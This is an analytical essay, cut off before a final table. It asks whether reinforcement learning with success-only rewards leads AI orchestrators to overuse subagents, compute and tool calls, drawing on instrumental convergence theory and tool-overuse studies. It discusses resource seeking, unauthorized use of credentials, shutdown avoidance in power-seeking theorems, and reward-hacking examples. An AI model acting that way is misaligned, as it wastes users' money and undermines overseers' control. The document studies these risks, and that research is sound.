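# Do trained AI orchestrators acquire more subagents, compute and tool calls than they need?

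## Orchestrators, subagents and how they are trained

An orchestrator is a language model that divides a task, delegates parts of it to subagents and combines the results. Subagents are further model instances that the orchestrator starts (or "spawns"). Both orchestrators and subagents can make tool calls, which are requests to an outside program such as a search engine, a code interpreter or another model. Every subagent and tool call costs money or takes time. Companies sell such systems for research and programming, and some developers now train models specifically as orchestrators.

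The instrumental convergence thesis gives AI safety researchers a particular reason to study that resource use. In *The superintelligent will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help them achieve their final goals. Gallow, who examines the thesis using decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*, lists resource acquisition and self-preservation among these intermediate goals. An orchestrator can acquire resources at every step of its work, which raises the question of whether training on success teaches it to take more than it needs.

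"More than it needs" can mean three things. Spending is useless if removing it would not lower the chance of success. It is uneconomic if it raises that chance, but the improvement is worth less than its cost to the person paying. Resource seeking means acquiring or keeping more resources than the current task uses or permits because they expand what the agent can do later. An orchestrator can waste a lot without seeking resources in this sense.

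### One question, from plan to answer

Suppose a user asks which of three chipmakers spent the largest share of its revenue on research last year. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial product that would handle this question roughly as follows.

1. The orchestrator reads the question and writes a plan. This costs tokens, the fragments of words in which providers measure and bill text. In Anthropic's system the orchestrator also saves the plan to a separate memory, because the system truncates its working text beyond 200,000 tokens.
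2. It spawns three subagents, one per company, and writes an assignment for each. That takes more tokens, and from here on three further model instances are running. The price now depends on which models they are, since a stronger model usually costs more per token.
3. Each subagent calls the search engine, reads what comes back and searches again. A call takes time and may carry a fee. The returned text is also input for the subagent's next step, so a search costs tokens as well.
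4. The subagents report, and the orchestrator combines their findings. In Anthropic's system it has to wait for the slowest of them. If the findings leave a gap, it can spawn more subagents and pay for another round.
5. The orchestrator writes the answer, and one more model instance goes through the material to attach citations.

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) simplifies the orchestrator's part in this loop so that in each round it either creates a subagent, which uses more compute, or submits the final answer and stops.

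Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of the field, gives a rough formula for the cost of one complete attempt. With simplified symbols it reads

C ≈ Σᵢ (Lᵢ · p + Tᵢ · q) + C₀

where Lᵢ is the number of tokens that subagent i uses, Tᵢ the number of its tool calls, p and q the cost of a token and of a call, and C₀ the orchestrator's own consumption. Some invented numbers show how it works. Let the three subagents use 20,000, 30,000 and 100,000 tokens, make 4, 6 and 20 searches, and finish after 40, 60 and 200 seconds. At 5 dollars per million tokens and 1 cent per search, with 10,000 tokens for the orchestrator, the answer costs 1.10 dollars. If the orchestrator gives the third company to a model at five times the price, the bill rises to 3.10 dollars.

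The subagents run in parallel, so the user waits about 200 seconds for the research instead of 300. A fourth subagent that repeated the first one's work would add 14 cents to the bill without lengthening the wait, so a developer who measured only elapsed time would not notice it.

Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many as a chat. On the company's internal research evaluation, a system with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2%. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use by itself explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and the BrowseComp result is a correlation, but these findings make it hard to treat a high token count as evidence of excess,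 at least on difficult search tasks.

### Prompted and trained orchestrators

Anthropic's account is mostly about prompting. The engineers gave existing Claude models written instructions and revised the instructions when something went wrong. Early versions spawned as many as 50 subagents for simple queries, so the engineers added rules to the prompt about how much effort to use: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding, 2 to 4 subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than 10 subagents for complex research. These rules did not change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

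A trained orchestrator is a model whose weights developers have adjusted by training it on orchestration tasks. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, to call search engines, code interpreters and much larger language models. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a far larger trained orchestrator.

Only trained orchestrators provide direct evidence of what training teaches. If a prompted orchestrator overspends, the cause may be the wording of the prompt, the model's pretraining text, or earlier training on unrelated tasks. Prompted models also differ widely in their habits. When Su and colleagues prompted off-the-shelf models to orchestrate, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed most of the work to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while Qwen3-8B, a small open model, relied heavily on GPT-5. Conclusions drawn from one prompted model may therefore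 not hold for another. The cleanest evidence comes from comparing one model before and after training, with the same tools and instructions.

The public cannot make this comparison for many well-known products. Zhang considers Kimi K2.5 the clearest public case of an orchestrator with a learned policy for spawning subagents. Published descriptions of two programming systems, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, cover subagents working in parallel but not whether the companies train the coordination itself. Heavy use of subagents in those products could therefore come from training or from instructions.

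The kind of training matters too. *AOrchestra* (2026) fine-tunes its orchestrator to copy expert trajectories, and separately improves the prompt over repeated runs without changing the weights. *DynaFlow* (2026) keeps a teacher model's trajectories that reach a correct answer and follow the delegation rules, then trains the orchestrator to reproduce the teacher's first step. An orchestrator trained by copying presumably learns the teacher's habits of resource use as well as its skill, so its heavy use of subagents, compute or tool calls may only reflect the teacher's. In a reinforcement learning stage, the model learns from its own attempts instead of a teacher's, and the scores of those attempts determine which behaviour becomes more likely.

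### Learning from outcomes

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task during training. In outcome reinforcement learning, developers score each rollout by its final result. In the reward that Su and colleagues use, the outcome term is 1 if the orchestrator solved the task and 0 if it did not, with GPT-5 judging whether answers match. They add terms for cost and user preference. If a developer uses the outcome term alone, the reward is success-only and does not depend on the resources the orchestrator used.

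The subagents usually do not learn during this process. *E³-Orch* (2026) updates only the orchestrator's parameters and treats the frozen subagents as part of the environment, much as it would a search engine. This makes resource use easier to study, because when the subagents and tools are fixed, any change in total use during training must come from the orchestrator's decisions, including the assignments it writes.

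A score of 1 means little until there is something to compare it with. An orchestrator that solves an easy task has done nothing remarkable, whereas one success among many failures on a hard task is worth learning from. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, makes the comparison within a group of rollouts on the same task. The current model attempts the task several times (64 times per question in *DeepSeekMath*), and each attempt gets a reward. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

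Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

The result Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i. A positive advantage makes the tokens the model wrote in that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The outcome version of GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a decisive search and a pointless one in the same orchestrator rollout would receive equal credit.

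The table gives the advantages of four rollouts under a success-only reward, on an easy question and a harder one. The rollouts use quite different amounts of resources. All four succeed on the easy question, but the one that uses the least fails on the harder question. The resource figures are again invented.

| Rollout | Subagents | Searches | Easy question: reward | Easy question: advantage | Hard question: reward | Hard question: advantage |
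|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 |
| B | 2 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 |
| C | 3 | 30 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 |
| D | 12 | 110 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 |

On the easy question every reward is 1, so the mean is 1 and all the differences are zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The reward therefore neither discourages nor encourages rollout D, which used 110 searches where 3 were enough. Only a separate term in the original version of GRPO can still change the model, by pulling it towards a fixed reference copy regardless of reward.

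How often this happens depends on how good the orchestrator already is. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that a group of N rollouts contains both successes and failures as 1 − μᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ, where μ is the chance that a single rollout succeeds. For groups of four, the probability is 88% when the model succeeds half the time, 34% when it succeeds nine times in ten, and 4% when it succeeds 99% of the time. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for mathematical reasoning, found that the share of questions with all-correct groups kept growing during training, and it filters out both all-correct and all-wrong groups. If an orchestrator were trained this way with a success-only reward, the filter would discard the tasks on which the orchestrator could most safely use fewer resources.

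The hard question does produce a signal, which discourages rollout A, which spawned no subagents, and encourages B, C and D equally. That is the right lesson if the subagents caused the successes. But D gets the same +0.58 as B despite using ten more subagents and 96 more searches, and the calculation ignores whether the extra searches helped. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the general property that all correct responses in a group share one advantage, so the objective does not depend on how the model divides its probability among them. Over many groups, resource use that correlates with success becomes more common, while resource use unrelated to success is not consistently encouraged or discouraged.

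It is also hard to estimate the value of a single decision from such data. Zhang points out that when an orchestrator spawns a subagent, the rollout does not show what would have happened from the same point without it. Comparing rollouts with and without a spawn mixes the effect of spawning with every other difference between them. Estimating the decision's effect requires data on both branches or further assumptions.

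Even when training rewards all correct solutions equally, their shares can change. Plyusov and colleagues show, in a simplified model of the update, that the total probability of correct solutions can rise while the probability of correct solutions missing from the sampled group falls. They also simulated a policy with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct, and found that it concentrated most strongly on a subset of correct actions at intermediate group sizes, though they caution against treating the exact boundaries as predictions for language models. A natural extrapolation is that training could also shift how many subagents an orchestrator uses. If an orchestrator could answer equally well with one subagent or three, and started out using three in nine attempts out of ten, about two in three groups of four attempts would contain no one-subagent attempt. Any update from such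 a group could reinforce only the use of three subagents. If the orchestrator had started out mostly using one, the same process would tend to reinforce that instead.

The way a training algorithm averages its loss can also increase spending. The original GRPO averages over the tokens within each rollout before it averages across rollouts, so each token in a long rollout carries less weight. A failed attempt of 10,000 tokens is discouraged a tenth as strongly per token as an equally bad attempt of 1,000. *DAPO* attributes an unhealthy growth in response length to this rule and replaces it with one that weights all tokens equally. Its experiments used a single model solving mathematics problems, without subagents, but GRPO's rule could also lengthen an orchestrator's rollouts, whether or not the extra tokens are useful.

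## What instrumental convergence predicts about an orchestrator's spending

A training algorithm's averaging rule could lengthen an orchestrator's rollouts by accident. The instrumental convergence thesis offers a more general reason to expect heavy spending, which is that resources help with almost any goal. How far this applies to subagents and searches depends on the version of the thesis and on who pays for the resources.

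### From a chess robot to a theorem

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted. The published version, Omohundro (2008), opens with a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. The reasoning about resources is clearest in *rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it develops subgoals of acquiring both. It also prefers to acquire them early so it can use them for longer.

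Omohundro also predicts a drive to use resources efficiently. A chess robot that spends its own money on tutors has less left for computing, so it should choose its tutors carefully. But an orchestrator rewarded only for success loses no reward by using more resources, and it gains nothing from budget left over when the rollout ends, so the efficiency drive gives it no reason to use less. If the developer caps the whole task at ten subagents, they become scarce, and an efficient orchestrator will save some for the parts of the task where they help most. Careful budgeting under a hard cap is therefore not evidence against the thesis.

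Bostrom (2012) argues that certain intermediate goals are useful to very different agents, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) calls the first claim "Goal Realization" and the second "Goal Pursuit". The second does not follow from the first, because agents usually care about several things at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

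A success-only reward narrows this gap. It includes no penalty for spending, so if another subagent raises the chance of a correct answer, training will tend to favour spawning it.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to put the inference on a formal footing. They work with Markov decision processes, which are models in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, with each step's reward discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 relative to the step before. They define the power of a state s as

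Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

where R is a reward function and V*(s) is the most discounted reward that an agent starting in s could collect under R. The average runs over many possible reward functions, so power measures how well placed the agent is before anyone says what its goal is. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it cannot influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

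Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever and gets that state's reward, so its power is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states takes the better one, so its power is 2/3. With ten such states, its power is 10/11. Additional options always help in this model, but each adds less than the one before.

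According to the theorem, if the futures open after one action include a relabelled copy of the futures open after another, the first action tends to be optimal. "Tends" means that, for any reward function, at least as many of the possible ways to shuffle its rewards among states favour the first action as favour the second. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so most shufflings favour avoiding it.

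This result requires an optimal agent, a finite number of states and an environment with the right symmetries. The word "most" also gives every shuffling equal weight, although, as Turner and colleagues point out, designers usually try to specify a good reward. The theorem is only about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies also accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents when γ is close to 1, meaning the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. That conjecture is the part of the thesis that matters most for an orchestrator's spending.

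### Thorstad's objections and Tarsney's reply

Thorstad criticises the argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's existence. The argument needs a stronger claim than Goal Pursuit, namely that agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad thinks existing defences of instrumental convergence, including Turner and colleagues' theorem, fall well short of showing this.

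Thorstad notes that "power" in the theorem only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales also seeks power in this sense. He also shows that the result depends on how the modeller defines the states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it can only do harmless things such as count sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and by the same theorem most shufflings favour entering it. One could answer that a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but that would mean the number of states was already a poor guide to the agent's behaviour.

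The objection most relevant to orchestrators is that an agent maximizes the values it has, so we can't predict what it will do from what most rearrangements of those values would favour. In Thorstad's example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him prefer robbery, but he was never likely to end up with the swapped values. Developers likewise do not pick an orchestrator's reward at random from all possible rewards.

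He adds that language models understand the unstated limits on a goal. He told GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible reasons. An orchestrator may similarly be able to infer that nobody wants to pay for dozens of subagents on a simple question. This is weak evidence about spending, because Anthropic's early research system ran on capable language models and still overspent on simple queries.

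*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is the best reply to an earlier paper by Thorstad and to Gallow. Tarsney represents an agent's situation by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. He asks what an agent with a randomly generated utility function would choose. If one option offers every lottery that another offers and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the larger set, though it may be indifferent. If the larger set improves on the smaller one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will make some sacrifice or take some risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute could have this second effect, but concedes that the claim involves "quite a bit of idealization".

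Tarsney acknowledges that this may predict little, because real choices usually involve trade-offs in which neither option includes everything the other offers. He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes poor wants a better chance at the few good ones. An orchestrator choosing between ten cheap subagents and one expensive one faces such a trade-off, and the bare thesis doesn't predict which it will choose.

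Tarsney does not defend the whole risk argument, and his reply does not remove Thorstad's doubts about catastrophe. But a claim about an orchestrator's spending needs only the modest premise that more of an all-purpose resource is useful when it costs the agent nothing. Gallow objected that this premise is a tautology on some definitions of power, since abilities that cost nothing can never be a disadvantage. Even if the premise is a tautology, a success-only reward comes close to meeting its condition, because it makes resources free to the orchestrator while someone else pays for them.

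### One policy, one reward

Turner and colleagues average over many reward functions partly because we may not know what a future agent will optimize. An orchestrator's developer, however, knows its reward. Their results also apply to an individual reward function, but the conclusion then concerns shuffled versions of that function, most of which would reward wrong answers or crashed programs. Since one can work out directly what the actual reward favours, there is little reason to consult a theorem about rewards nobody uses.

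The other mismatch is that trained policies are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. A decision procedure is "retargetable" towards a set of outcomes if, whenever it avoids that set, some rearrangement of its parameters would make it choose from the set instead. In the paper's simplest example, Pac-Man can die at once or survive to eat a cherry or an apple. For every utility function that ranks death first, two rearranged versions rank a fruit first. This counting argument can work even if the procedure doesn't maximize utility perfectly.

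Their longer example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with many rooms and few rewards. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, does not explore well enough to leave the first room, so rewarding it for items in other rooms cannot train it to fetch them. An algorithm that explores better can be trained to go where the reward is. Something similar should hold for orchestrators, because reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that occurs in rollouts. If an orchestrator never exceeds its subagent limit in any rollout, rewarding success will not directly teach it to do so, however useful that would be.

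Turner and Tadepalli also caution that a policy trained on a reward may not pursue that reward in new situations. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) build on this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent has learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation.

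This means that knowing the reward removes less uncertainty about the orchestrator's goal than it seemed to. If the reward depends only on success, "answer correctly", "answer correctly after consulting as many sources as possible" and "answer correctly and keep your subagents running" could all earn full marks on the same training tasks. But their proof concerns shutdown, and it would take a further argument to show that most of the compatible goals favour hoarding compute.

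Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, takes seriously the objection that developers who actively try may find it fairly easy to train systems not to seek power in unintended ways. A developer who rewards only success is not trying to limit the orchestrator's use of resources. Results from such training therefore show what happens by default, but are weak evidence of how hard the default would be to change.

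### How many subagents are worth spawning

In a toy model, an orchestrator spawns n subagents at once. Each finds the answer with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and the orchestrator recognizes a correct answer when it gets one. The task fails only if every subagent fails, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, and the nth subagent adds 0.5ⁿ to it.

If there is no penalty for using subagents, the best number is the largest the system allows, since every additional subagent helps a little. Now suppose each one carries a penalty of 0.05, on a scale where success is worth 1. The nth subagent is worth adding as long as its benefit, 0.5ⁿ, exceeds 0.05. The fourth adds 0.0625 and the fifth only about 0.031, so the best number is four.

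| Subagents | Chance of success | Success minus price | Groups of eight in which all succeed | Chance of success if subagents can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.450 | under 1% | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.650 | 10% | 0.677 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.725 | 34% | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.738 | 60% | 0.764 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.719 | 78% | 0.750 |
| 6 | 0.984 | 0.684 | 88% | 0.724 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.499 | 99% | 0.598 |

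The number of subagents worth buying depends on how hard the task is. If each subagent succeeds nine times in ten, it is worth buying two. If each succeeds one time in ten, it is worth buying seven. If each succeeds less than one time in twenty, even the first costs more than it contributes. So when subagents have a price, sensible spending rises with difficulty up to a point and then drops to zero.

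If the reward doesn't penalise using subagents, an optimal orchestrator would use as many as it is allowed, but a trained one may never reach that limit. GRPO scores each rollout against the others in its group, so a group in which every rollout succeeds gives no training signal about how many subagents to use. Once the orchestrator habitually uses six, every rollout succeeds in about 88% of groups of eight. Groups with failures still favour more subagents on average. For example, if half the rollouts in a group use five subagents and half use six, a failure is about twice as likely to come from a rollout with five. But in 83% of such groups, every rollout succeeds. The number of subagents should therefore rise quickly at first and then level off below the limit, at a point that depends on group size and the length of training. This plateau can occur even while the orchestrator still has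 an incentive to use more subagents.

The model overstates the value of extra subagents because it treats them as independent. Several copies of the same AI model may run similar searches and make the same mistakes. Suppose that one question in five can't be answered by any subagent, and that each subagent has a 0.625 chance of answering each of the others. A single subagent still succeeds half the time, but adding more can't raise the chance of success above 0.8. Only the first three subagents each add more than the 0.05 needed to justify using them.

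Extra subagents can also do harm by returning a convincing wrong answer or by filling the orchestrator's working text with material that crowds out what it needs. If each subagent has a 5% chance of ruining the whole attempt, the chance of success is (1 − 0.5ⁿ) × 0.95ⁿ, shown in the last column of the table. It peaks at four subagents and falls to about 0.6 at ten. Here a success-only reward is enough to discourage excess. Training should also correct the excess easily, because at ten subagents about 98% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures. If a trained orchestrator still used ten subagents under these conditions, the usefulness of resources could not explain it.

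### Useless spending, uneconomic spending and resource seeking

In the harmless version of the model, an orchestrator could spawn six subagents together, or spawn up to six one at a time and stop at the first correct answer. Either way it succeeds 98.4% of the time, but spawning them one at a time uses just under two subagents on average. So if the user does not mind waiting, about four of the six subagents spawned together are useless.

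A success-only reward scores the two orchestrators equally, and the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't predict which one training will produce. In Tarsney's results, an agent is likewise indifferent to a larger budget that doesn't help it achieve its actual goal, and Tarsney assumes that it then chooses at random. If trained orchestrators consistently spend on things that don't affect success, the cause must be something other than the usefulness of resources.

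The thesis also predicts uneconomic spending. At a true price of 0.05, the fifth subagent and all later ones raise the chance of success by less than they cost the person paying, but a success-only reward still favours them. This prediction is not very distinctive, because a contractor who earns a bonus for results and charges every expense to the client would behave in much the same way, as would any learning system that repeats what works. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls a reward misspecified to the extent that it fails to match its designer's actual preferences. A reward that ignores the price of subagents is plainly misspecified in this sense, and a developer can address the resulting spending by including the price.

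The thesis is worrying because of resource seeking. An orchestrator would be seeking resources if it kept subagents running after it had the answer, or obtained a higher spending limit than the task required, because these would be useful later. The harm would then go beyond the money spent, and putting a price on subagents may not prevent it. But this behaviour benefits the orchestrator only if it can use the resources later. In ordinary success-only training, the rollout ends with the answer, and nothing the orchestrator has accumulated carries over to the next task. Longer tasks, or a memory and budget that persist between tasks, would supply the missing incentive. Turner and colleagues' conjecture about accumulation likewise concerns agents that give the distant future nearly full weight.

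Some cases fall in between. An orchestrator might use credentials it has no permission to use because they help with its current task. A reward based only on task success would reinforce this whenever it worked, since the reward accounts for neither permission nor price. This is more serious than running up a large bill, but it does not by itself show that the orchestrator seeks resources for later use.

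### Other causes of high spending

Heavy spending that fits the thesis can have other causes, the most mundane of which is habit from earlier training. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key per box. Keys were scarcer than boxes in training, but when the test supplied more keys than boxes, the agent went on collecting keys, most of which it could no longer use. It had probably just learned that picking up keys was good, though an observer who saw only the test might have concluded that it was stockpiling resources. Thorstad doubts that language models would make such a crude mistake, since they can explain why collecting surplus keys is pointless. That may be right for keys, but a language model could much more plausibly have picked up a habit of searching again to be safe.

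A developer may also directly reward tool calls or the spawning of subagents. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to grab a ball but learned to place its claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the human judges. An orchestrator rewarded for each call could similarly learn to make calls that accomplish nothing. It should overuse whichever resource is rewarded, even on easy tasks, but not the others.

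Insurance is harder to separate from the thesis. An orchestrator that cannot tell whether an answer is correct may send a second subagent to check it. If the first answer was right, the second subagent looks useless in hindsight, even though it raised the chance of success when the orchestrator spawned it. Tarsney counts information among the things that nearly any agent has reason to acquire, because free information never removes an option. Insurance differs in that it should stop once the uncertainty is gone. If the orchestrator has a reliable way to verify answers, the extra checking should mostly disappear.

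The remaining cause is an artefact of the learning algorithm, such as uncorrected drift in all-success groups or GRPO's averaging rule. Spending of this kind should change when the developer alters the group size or the averaging rule without changing the reward. A very small penalty per subagent should also remove much of it. When all the rollouts in a group succeed, their rewards differ only because of the penalty, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, so a penalty of 0.001 per subagent produces practically the same advantages as a penalty of 0.05.

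The size of the penalty needed to reduce spending therefore helps show how much of that spending was useless. In the toy model, a penalty of 0.001 per subagent would give an orchestrator reason to drop every useless subagent, but it would still be worth spawning nine, because the ninth adds about 0.002 to the chance of success. Reducing the number to four takes a penalty just above 0.031, about thirty times higher. If a very small penalty makes spending collapse without reducing success, most of the spending was useless. If spending falls gradually as the penalty rises, and success falls slightly with it, the orchestrator was getting real improvements that were small for the resources used.

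The table lists the implications of each explanation, inferred from the definitions and the toy model. They assume that training continues after the developer adds a price.

| Cause | The reward includes a price | The task becomes easier | Another type of resource is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for the present task | Spending falls gradually as the price rises | Less pressure to add subagents, because fewer rollouts fail | The orchestrator uses it if it helps with this task |
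| Habit from earlier training | Spending falls only as training overwrites the habit | Little change | The orchestrator mostly keeps to the familiar resource |
| Reward for calls or spawning | Spending falls once the price exceeds the bonus | Spending stays high | The orchestrator ignores it unless it also earns a bonus |
| Insurance against uncertainty | Spending falls first where answers are easy to check | Spending falls | The orchestrator switches to whatever settles the doubt |
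| Artefact of the algorithm | A very small price removes much of it | Excess may grow, because more groups succeed throughout | No consistent preference |
| Resource seeking | Acquisition shifts to whatever has no price | Acquisition continues after the task is solved | The orchestrator prefers resources that last and serve many purposes |

Several of these causes can operate at once, and an experiment that varied only the price could not distinguish all of them. For example, habit and resource seeking could both persist on easy tasks and, for a while, after a price is introduced. The type of resource an orchestrator acquires distinguishes them better. A larger budget or a longer-lived credential would be worth more than another search to an orchestrator that seeks resources, but of no particular use to one that searches out of habit.

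## Tool use when only success is rewarded

The most detailed training evidence comes from single agents, which are models that call tools but start no subagents. A success-only reward doesn't penalize a single agent for making calls, just as it doesn't penalize an orchestrator for starting subagents. Researchers can also check more easily whether a single agent needed a call, because they can remove the tool and let the model try again. In the published experiments, success-only training tripled the number of calls in one case and nearly eliminated them in another.

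### Tool overuse before success-only training

Some heavy tool use is present before this kind of training starts. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, define a tool overuse rate as

O = α · β

where α is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without tools, and β is the share of those questions on which it calls a tool anyway when it has one. A model that could answer 80 of 100 questions unaided, and called a tool on half of those 80, would have a rate of 40%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the rate was 66.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30.3% for Mistral-7B, two small open models.

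The calls counted in this rate may still have been useful, because a model that solves a problem once without a calculator may get it wrong the next time. Comparing accuracy with and without tools is a better guide to whether the calls helped. With tools, Llama averaged 2.5 calls per GSM8K problem and got 83.2% right, against 82.3% without them. Mistral averaged 3.6 calls and its accuracy rose from 50.6% to 55.3%, so some of its calls helped. On MINTQA, which asks about recent and obscure facts, Mistral averaged 6.5 calls and its accuracy fell from 19.6% to 10.3%.

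*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with tasks of controlled difficulty. An easy task might ask for the capital of France or the output of a one-line program, while a hard one might ask about an invented entity that appears only in the lookup tool. The paper tests six open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, at first without any instruction to use tools more or less. On 750 easy tasks, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482, or about two per task, although most models can solve these tasks without any calls.

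To test how much the tool calls helped, Sun and colleagues reduced them in several ways and calculated the accuracy lost per call saved, which is the drop in accuracy in percentage points divided by the drop in average calls per task. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Way of reducing calls | Easy tasks: calls saved per task | Easy tasks: points lost | Easy tasks: cost per saved call | Hard tasks: calls saved per task | Hard tasks: points lost | Hard tasks: cost per saved call |
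|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt describes tools as expensive | 0.55 | 6.3 | 11.3 | 0.35 | 11.1 | 31.5 |
| Prompt forbids tools | 0.72 | 18.1 | 25.2 | 0.69 | 41.4 | 60.4 |
| Classifier decides task by task | 0.66 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.24 | 0.8 | 3.4 |

Forbidding tools lowered scores by 18.1 points even on easy tasks, so some of the calls there helped. The classifier in the last row was much better at identifying the calls that didn't help. To train it, the researchers made each model attempt a set of tasks without tools and recorded which ones it failed. The classifier then learned to predict failure from the model's internal activations just before the model began to write. When the classifier predicted success, the researchers began the model's reply with a statement that it could solve the task directly. This removed 0.66 calls per easy task and lowered scores by 1.1 points. The model's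 weights stayed the same, so most of the removed calls must have been nearly useless.

The classifier's accuracy also suggests why the models make surplus calls. It scored between 0.89 and 0.96 across the six models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a model's activations already contain information about whether a task needs a tool, habit becomes a more convincing explanation for the surplus calls and uncertainty a less convincing one. Uncertainty could still be a cause, because a model may not use everything that a classifier can extract from its activations.

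Before training, models also call tools at the wrong times. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, had models answer each mathematics problem 1,024 times without tools and then gave them a Python interpreter. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it had solved in more than 90% of its attempts without tools, and often made no calls on problems it had almost never solved. Qian and colleagues likewise found that large models such as GPT-4o sometimes failed to use tools they needed.

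All these models had already been instruction-tuned, and their developers may have trained them on tool calls. The measurements show what tool-use habits a model has at the start of success-only training, but not where those habits came from.

### A rise on competition mathematics

The clearest increase in tool use under a success-only reward is in the second half of Zeng and colleagues' study. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. The models first imitated worked examples of tool use, then went through reinforcement learning with the DAPO algorithm and a reward of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. During reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 tool turns per problem, with a limit of 16, on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult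 high-school competition. The 3-billion-parameter model's tool use increased especially quickly.

To judge whether the new level of tool use was excessive, Zeng and colleagues introduced a benchmark called tool@1024. They sampled up to 1,024 attempts per problem from the model after imitation but before reinforcement learning. For each problem, they found the maximum number of calls required to reach a correct answer, then averaged these maximums across problems. They treat this average as an upper bound on reasonable use, and the models trained with reinforcement learning consistently exceeded it.

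Suppose the earlier model solves a problem in 300 of its 1,024 attempts, using between one and four calls each time it succeeds. On the most natural reading of the definition, the problem's maximum is four. If the trained model averages seven calls on it, at least three look unnecessary, since a weaker version of the same model solved the problem without them. But suppose the earlier model fails all 1,024 attempts at a second problem, and the trained model solves it with nine calls. The earlier model's attempts then give no estimate of how many calls the problem needs, and it may need all nine.

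The benchmark can also be too high, because a correct attempt with four calls may contain three pointless ones that still count towards the maximum. So exceeding tool@1024 shows that training moved the model well beyond its earlier behaviour, but not that the additional calls were useless. A more direct test would cap the trained model at tool@1024 calls and check whether its accuracy fell.

Accuracy rose along with the number of calls. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the average number of calls in brackets. The last row for each model shows the results with a penalty for calls.

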